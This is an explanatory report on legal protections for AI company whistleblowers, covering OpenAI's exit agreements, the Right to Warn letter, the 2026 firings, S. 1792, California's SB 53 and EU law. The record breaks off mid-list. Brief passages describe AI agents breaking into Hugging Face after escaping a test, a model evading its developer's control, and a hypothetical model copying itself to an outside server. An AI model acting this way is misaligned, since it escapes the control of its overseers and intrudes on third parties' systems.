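# Would whistleblower protections for AI company employees invite bad-faith leaks and disruption?

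## Why did AI company employees ask for legal protection?

Since 2024, employees of AI companies and their supporters have asked lawmakers to stop companies from punishing staff who report dangers. Critics say such laws would invite false complaints, costly lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. Knowing what protection the employees wanted, and why they thought they lacked it, helps in judging these objections.

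Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. A protected channel is a recipient to whom the law lets workers report without punishment. Retaliation means harming a worker because of a report, for example through dismissal, demotion or threats. Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the motive. An engineer who sends a reporter the results of a botched safety test is both whistleblowing and leaking. Warning a manager about the test would only be whistleblowing, and sending the reporter a product plan would only be leaking.

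A bad-faith report here means one that the worker knows is false. A true report made out of spite is called a grudge report.

Companies restrict what staff say mainly through two kinds of contract. Nondisclosure agreements, which technology companies use routinely, forbid sharing confidential information, and a company can defend them as a way to protect its secrets. Nondisparagement agreements protect a company's reputation by forbidding criticism of it, even on the basis of public facts. The argument over AI started with nondisparagement agreements.

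### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. It contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses, and the ban on criticism lasted for life. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

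Equity is a stake in the company, and it vests once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, often most of their compensation. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual". In two cases that Vox examined, the departing employees had seven days to decide.

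Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, but he wanted to keep the right to criticise his former employer. The best-known case behind the demand for protection was therefore a dispute over criticism rather than leaking.

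Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In the statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, called this embarrassing and said "i did not know this was happening". Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature made the denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read every clause.

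On 23 May, within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their nondisparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to disparage, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Press coverage forced the change, not a court or regulator. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for a federal statute, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection". The worry is that a company that drops a threat because of bad publicity can bring it back when the publicity fades.

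A later resignation shows how freely a departing employee can speak without such a clause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could end humanity. He had been there for four months and gave up equity that would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). People who quit normally lose their unvested equity, so his position was different from Kokotajlo's. "Whistleblower" is also a loose description, because Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would come under pressure to do so.

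### The Right to Warn letter

Two weeks after the exit agreements became public, a group of insiders turned their grievance into a set of proposals. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, but had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements restricted what they could say.

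The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This complaint was narrower but more important for the later legislation. For example, a researcher might believe that a company rushed its tests of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If no statute requires the tests, there may be no violation to report, even if the model is dangerous.

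The signers addressed their four demands to the companies themselves:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism over risks, and no company may punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the same recipients and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
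4. Companies should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand goes furthest because it would shield some leaks, while the first three would let people criticise, report and debate without revealing the company's secrets. The signers said that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should raise concerns through it first. Until then, employees were to "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The letter gives no test for when a process is adequate or has failed, and doesn't specify who would decide. In practice, that would often be the person with the documents. People who worry that protection means a licence to leak can point to this demand, though it is one of four, and the signers were requesting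 a company pledge rather than drafting a law.

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names. Kokotajlo said in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

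OpenAI committed to little in its public response. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Meanwhile, one or more anonymous OpenAI insiders had tried using existing law. In June 2024 they filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and in July a letter from their lawyers to the SEC's chair became public. They went to the SEC because its Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule also covers privately held companies, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) pointed out.

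The insiders' law firm summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). There were four:

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
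- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, so that a regulator might never learn of the clauses.
- Employees had to waive the money that Congress meant whistleblowers to have. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a large penalty a share of it, and a worker who has signed that share away has less reason to come forward.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure clause, to make the company tell current and former employees about their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. They wanted penalties even if OpenAI had already fixed its contracts. The SEC had set a precedent in 2015, when it sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a similar clause even though KBR had agreed to change the wording.

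OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, according to Legal Dive. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

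No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public, so the allegations remain unproven. When The Washington Post published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). But even if the insiders had won, the main gap would have remained, because the rule protects only talk about securities violations, and a dangerous model is not one unless the company has also misled its investors.

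That gap came up again on 17 September 2024, when former insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, who had signed the June letter, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, both asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protection. They gave the same reason as the letter, which was that existing protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and few laws applied to AI.

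### What the companies have promised since

Companies could have weakened the demand for legal protection by making credible promises of their own, and a few have tried. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit papers. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies, assessed Anthropic's in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It found that four other leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, had published nothing or only fragments. The Information reported that OpenAI has since updated its policy.

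Anthropic's document covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Staff can report anonymously through an outside software tool. Reports go to the executive in charge of the policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that executive. The company forbids retaliation and promises to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. Other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies that it had not published. The document partly meets the letter's second demand, since a breach of the scaling policy may not break any law, but reports go only to people inside the company.

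Outside assessors have mostly judged how open the companies are, because they cannot judge much else. On the Initiative's scale, a company at Level 0 discloses only that it has a policy, a company at Level 1 lets outsiders read it, and a company at Level 2 also publishes results, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints and whistleblowers who later left. When Anthropic published, no leading AI company had reached Level 2. The Initiative itself stresses that a high score would not show that a system works.

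The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has also examined their conduct. Its *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) credits Anthropic with renouncing nondisparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and notes no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incident there between the summer and November of 2025. A few months without a reported incident is weak evidence that the company treats its critics well, because it could also mean that critics kept quiet.

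There is some evidence of the second problem across the industry. The Initiative found, in interviews and an anonymous survey for its campaign page *AI Companies*, that many insiders did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The Initiative gives no sample size, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably warier than their colleagues, so these findings cannot show how common the fear is.

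The Initiative also cites SEC figures showing that about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who had reported internally first. Because most people start inside, and a company can hardly punish a report it does not know about, internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if few of them suffered any. The 95% figure therefore does not prove that internal reporting usually leads to retaliation, but it does explain why a promise without a legal remedy may not persuade a nervous employee.

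### The campaigns

Whistleblower organisations have pushed for both legal protection and published company policies. In June 2025 more than 20 groups wrote to Congress in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley had introduced in May. In July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) called on companies to publish their reporting policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. It argued that publication would not harm a company competitively, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. That seems right, so a need for secrecy is unlikely to explain why the other four companies have not published theirs.

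One company sent the Initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaigning, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The companies' positions on legislation also don't fully match their policies. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Yet Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which contains such provisions, in September 2025.

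### The dismissals of 2026

Two disputes at OpenAI, whose policy has been public longer than any other company's, have since tested how much such promises protect employees. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation. The case illustrates the opposite difficulty equally well, since an employer with a genuine reason to dismiss a critic would look the same to outsiders as one that was retaliating.

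Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). News reports said confidential information had gone to an outside safety organisation.

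Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. They said the company was writing its rules for that work as it went along. Balesni had been negotiating a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. Executives and board members knew about the negotiations, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email, through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source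 of a press leak about new model designs.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) cites the firings as proof that self-policing fails. It is an advocacy piece, and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The researchers defend themselves differently, saying they were doing their jobs. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

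A whistleblower statute might not have helped them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said that existing law protects Californians who report to the government or within their company (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that covers disclosure to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. Yet the signers of the 2024 letter had asked companies to accept "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" as one of the recipients of disclosures.

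## Which disclosures do the laws and bills protect?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Employees can report to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The section doesn't cover contractors or warnings about dangers that break no law. New York's law is broader on both points, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

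Federal law has a similar gap. Sayidali and colleagues point out that no single federal statute covers all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only if they come from government employees. Private-sector workers rely on statutes that each cover one kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A law for AI companies therefore has to define a reportable danger without relying on a violation of an existing rule, and the laws and bills differ most in how they define it.

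### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would set a national rule. Grassley introduced it in May with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, not only AI developers. For example, a hospital employee who reported an unlawful use of an AI system could qualify for protection. The bill's definition of AI excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

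The bill protects reports about two kinds of matter:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

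The second half of the "AI violation" definition answers the complaint in the 2024 letter, because the danger need not break any law.

The bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that the conduct they report is a vulnerability or violation, and it covers more than reports to regulators, though it is often described as protecting only good-faith reports to them. Reasonable belief is a stricter test than good faith in the sense of honest belief, because it also requires that a person with the worker's knowledge could have believed the report. A sincere but baseless alarm is therefore unprotected, as is a bad-faith report that the worker knows to be false. A report made out of a grudge can still be protected, because motive isn't part of the test. The phrase "bad faith" appears only once in the bill, in a rule about workers who delay their own cases at the Labor Department.

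The bill would protect workers who report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who report inside the company to a supervisor or a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the misconduct. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, the general public or private safety organisations, so it would not have protected Kokotajlo's public criticism of OpenAI.

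A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill allows years for the lawsuit, up to a maximum of ten, but workers may have only 90 days to file the first complaint. That is the deadline in the aviation whistleblower statute from which the bill borrows its complaint procedure, and the bill sets no other.

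No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before the worker seeks relief. A company could still write an intimidating confidentiality clause, because the bill would not punish it for doing so, though the clause would be unenforceable against a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC rule that the OpenAI insiders invoked. They reason that an employee who is unsure of the law may obey an unenforceable clause anyway.

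Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The claim about what a worker must establish seems overstated, since the bill protects reports of conduct that the worker *reasonably believes* to be a violation, and that standard should cover the company's response as well as the danger. But the phrase creates a problem for the first person to report a danger, because a company can hardly have failed to respond to something it has not yet heard about.

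### California's SB 53

A narrower California law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Employees elsewhere could not be sure that the law covered them unless their company disclosed how much computing power it had used.

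SB 53 protects workers in two ways. The less obvious one, which may matter more, is that it creates legal duties whose violations employees can report. Frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking any of these duties is a violation of law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. For example, skipping a test promised in the framework used to be only a broken promise, but it is now a violation that an engineer can report with legal protection.

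The other form of protection covers disclosures about dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that this could include most staff whose work relates to safety or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. It reads the law as excluding contractors. A law firm's summary on JD Supra describes them as protected, but LawAI's reading fits the definition better because the definition refers to employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

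A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

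- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, whatever its scale, and neither do hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. LawAI also worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a novel risk meets the threshold. The reasonable-cause test helps, since the employee need not be right about the numbers, but an employee who expects 20 deaths is clearly describing a risk below the threshold.

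Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. To use it, a covered employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency duties. The company must update the employee every month and its board every quarter. SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who sent a report. LawAI points out that an employee whose belief is honest but unreasonable may use the channel, but has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company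 identifies them.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine alone is negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A lawsuit by the worker is a larger threat, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered more people than SB 53. Its definition of "employee" included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would have protected reports to the attorney general or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if the employer had broken no law. Its damage threshold was $500 million, half of SB 53's.

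### The European Union

The EU applies its existing Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to AI instead of having a separate whistleblower law for it. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive covers reports of infringements of the Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not change this article. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, had already opened its own reporting channel.

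The directive covers many more people than either American text, including self-employed workers, the staff of contractors and suppliers, and whistleblowers' relatives who could face retaliation in their own work. But it protects a narrower range of reports, those about breaches of EU law rather than danger as such. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A worker who sees a developer ignoring a serious danger may therefore have grounds to suspect a breach.

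The directive requires the person to have had reasonable grounds to believe at the time that the information was true, whatever their motive. Unlike the American texts, it sometimes protects people who go to the press or the public. They are protected if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success.

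In return, member states must penalise people who *knowingly* report or publish false information. The directive lets each country set the penalties, provided they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and requires compensation for any resulting damage. S. 1792 has no equivalent, so a worker who lied would lose protection but face no penalty under the bill itself.

### One warning under each regime

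Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer in California believes that a test environment will not contain a model, and that no law has been broken. The Hugging Face break-in began with such an escape from a cybersecurity test. The table shows whether each regime would bar the company from punishing the evaluator for a warning, depending on who receives it. "No" does not mean the warning is illegal. The last row applies the same facts to a developer in the EU.

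| Law or bill | Evaluator's status | Manager | State attorney general | Senator's office | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Employee | No | No | No | No |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Contractor | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Covered employee | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Unclear | No |
| SB 53 | Contractor | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
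| S. 1792 (not enacted) | Employee or contractor | Unclear for a first warning; yes after a poor response | Probably, after a poor response | Yes, after a poor response | No |
| EU directive | Employee or contractor | No | No | No | No |

The entries for S. 1792 assume that the danger is substantial and specific. The state attorney general is marked "probably" because the bill lists law enforcement agencies without naming state ones, and Gitau and colleagues want state agencies named. The evaluator might also avoid the problem of the first warning by reporting a security vulnerability, because that half of the bill doesn't require a failure to respond. The model's ability to copy itself to an outside server could count as a vulnerability, since someone else might then acquire the model.

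The answers under SB 53 and EU law depend heavily on the assumption that nobody has broken the law. If the developer's published framework promised secure containment, any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company had broken that promise could tell the state attorney general. In the EU, an employee with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act could report it through the company's internal channel or to the authorities, and in an emergency to the press.

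An evaluator at an independent testing organisation would be less protected than the table suggests. S. 1792 restrains an employer that pays the worker, and the developer often does not pay an outside tester. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. They say the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

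### What is before Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further progress on the bill as of April 2026. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no further progress on the House companion, H.R. 3460, as of May.

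In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, though S. 1792 already covers them. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and there was no public sign that it had accepted the amendment. A House draft of the same bill contains a separate programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department. It includes "protected disclosures", but the law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), found the other details vague.

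*The Great American AI Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its whistleblower section copies much of S. 1792, including the recipients, the remedies and the ban on waivers. But it limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law and omits security vulnerabilities. It still covers dangers, through a cross-reference to the disclosures that the Whistleblower Protection Act protects. The cross-reference avoids the disputed words about a company's response. But a company could argue that the borrowed provisions do not fit its staff, because they describe disclosures by federal employees and job applicants.

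The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Section 1102.5 would survive as a law of general application. SB 53's protections for covered employees could be blocked if a court saw them as regulating model development rather than employment. The federal whistleblower section has no expiry date, so it would outlast the ban.

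On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill omits the draft's whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, covering matters such as transparency, audits and emergency orders, and none protects workers. The ninth would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the summary names SB 53 as a target. If those state duties were blocked, employees could no longer report breaches of them. Californians could still use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the new federal duties, but workers in states with weaker laws might have no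 equivalent. The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Trahan has since backed a broader whistleblower bill with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The bill would cover much of the technology industry.

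S. 1792, its House companion, the FRONTIER Act and the Federal Trade Commission bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The June amendment will survive only if it is in the final defence bill. The Great American AI Act was a draft with no formal status.

### The complaint that the texts are too narrow

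Advocates want more than any of these texts offers. Much of the detailed criticism comes from a few people, with Koch co-writing both critiques of the federal bill and LawAI's analysis of SB 53, but readers can check most of the criticism against the texts' wording. For example, Gitau and colleagues note that S. 1792 covers breaches of federal law but not state law, even though states have passed most of the rules on AI. A researcher who told a federal agency that a company had broken SB 53 would be protected under the bill only if the breach also involved a substantial danger or a security lapse.

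They also think the remedies suit ordinary salaries better than AI companies' pay. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. Doubling the lost pay may not help much if a court excludes unvested shares, and the case law on this is unsettled. They would have the bill explicitly mention equity, protect workers whose visas depend on the employer, and set fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

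Their most contentious proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. A worker would qualify if internal or external reporting had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the worker reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected. They concede that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly right for private companies, but federal employees already have some protection of this kind, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had disclosed information to a reporter.

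The proposal resembles the EU's rule and is more precise than the fourth demand of the 2024 letter. It still lets workers bypass every official recipient if they reasonably believe that reporting to them would be useless. Of all the changes the advocates want, this one would do the most to turn a whistleblower law into protection for leaks. Neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 contains it.

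## Would protection bring false or malicious complaints?

Few companies have made this objection in public. Anthropic made it most clearly in a July 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Anthropic accepted that whistleblower protection made sense, but feared spurious whistleblowing that would leak intellectual property or disrupt companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. It asked Wiener to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety plan or failed to follow it. The final bill did not include that limit.

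Other large companies said little about the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047. OpenAI argued in its letter against the bill that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had narrower whistleblower provisions, and OpenAI and Meta both responded favourably. Apparently they had not found whistleblower protection itself unacceptable, though companies may say more in private lobbying than in public letters.

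The general worry is older than the AI industry. In a 1996 book on New York City's administration, Anechiarico and Jacobs wrote that "disgruntled, incompetent, or otherwise poorly performing employees" would file whistleblower claims to keep their jobs or harass their supervisors. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) quotes this passage along with a 2004 complaint from a practitioner who dealt with reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The practitioner said that some workers raised issues with "some merit" to shield their own marginal performance. Such reports are a different problem from false ones, which waste everyone's time. A regulator can still use a true report from a selfish worker, even if it irritates the company.

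### Colorado's failed bill

Colorado had the fullest public argument over an AI whistleblower bill, in 2025. House Bill 1212, sponsored by Democrat Manny Rutinel and Republican Matt Soper, would have protected workers who warned their company or the authorities about breaches of public-safety law, misleading statements about safety, or substantial risks to the public that broke no law. After amendments, it applied only to developers that spent at least $100 million a year on training models and at least $20 million on a single model. This covered roughly the ten largest developers in the world, according to TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*.

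Lobbyists for TechNet, a technology industry group, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because a state task force was still working on AI rules. They also warned of large lawsuits over lapses such as a missed monthly update to a worker who had used the company's anonymous channel. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a court could order reinstatement, the greater of lost pay or $10,000, punitive damages and legal fees. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Competitive Council called this "a pretty punitive remedy for a bill that's written so broadly".

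Governor Jared Polis opposed the bill too. Michael McReynolds, of the governor's technology office, told the committee that companies might move staff to states where workplace disagreements did not end in punitive damages. His testimony came closest to raising the fear of malicious complaints, but nobody at the hearing is on record as predicting that workers would lie. The bill as introduced also protected workers who only threatened to disclose information. Opponents could have made more of this, because a disgruntled employee could use such a threat to bargain with the company.

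Supporters answered that Colorado's existing law covered hazards inside the workplace, not products that might harm the public. Jennifer Gibson, director of PSST, which helps technology workers who want to speak out, said the bill would assure staff that they could go outside the company if nobody inside listened. Some Democrats wanted the bill to also cover financial harm and privacy violations.

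The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 7 votes to 3 on 4 March. The full House then kept postponing its debate. On 5 May it put the bill off until 9 May, two days after the end of the session, which killed it. Because the full House never voted on the bill, it is hard to know which objection mattered most.

### How the law filters complaints

S. 1792 deals with weak complaints mainly through the aviation statute's rules on who must prove what, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which Congress passed in 2000. A worker who complains of retaliation goes through four steps at the Labor Department:

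1. The worker makes an initial showing that a protected report contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. Without it, the department must dismiss the complaint and may not investigate.
2. The employer can prevent an investigation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing if the worker had never made the report.
3. If the investigation goes ahead, the worker must prove that the report was a contributing factor. It need not have been the main one.
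4. The employer still wins if it proves, again with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

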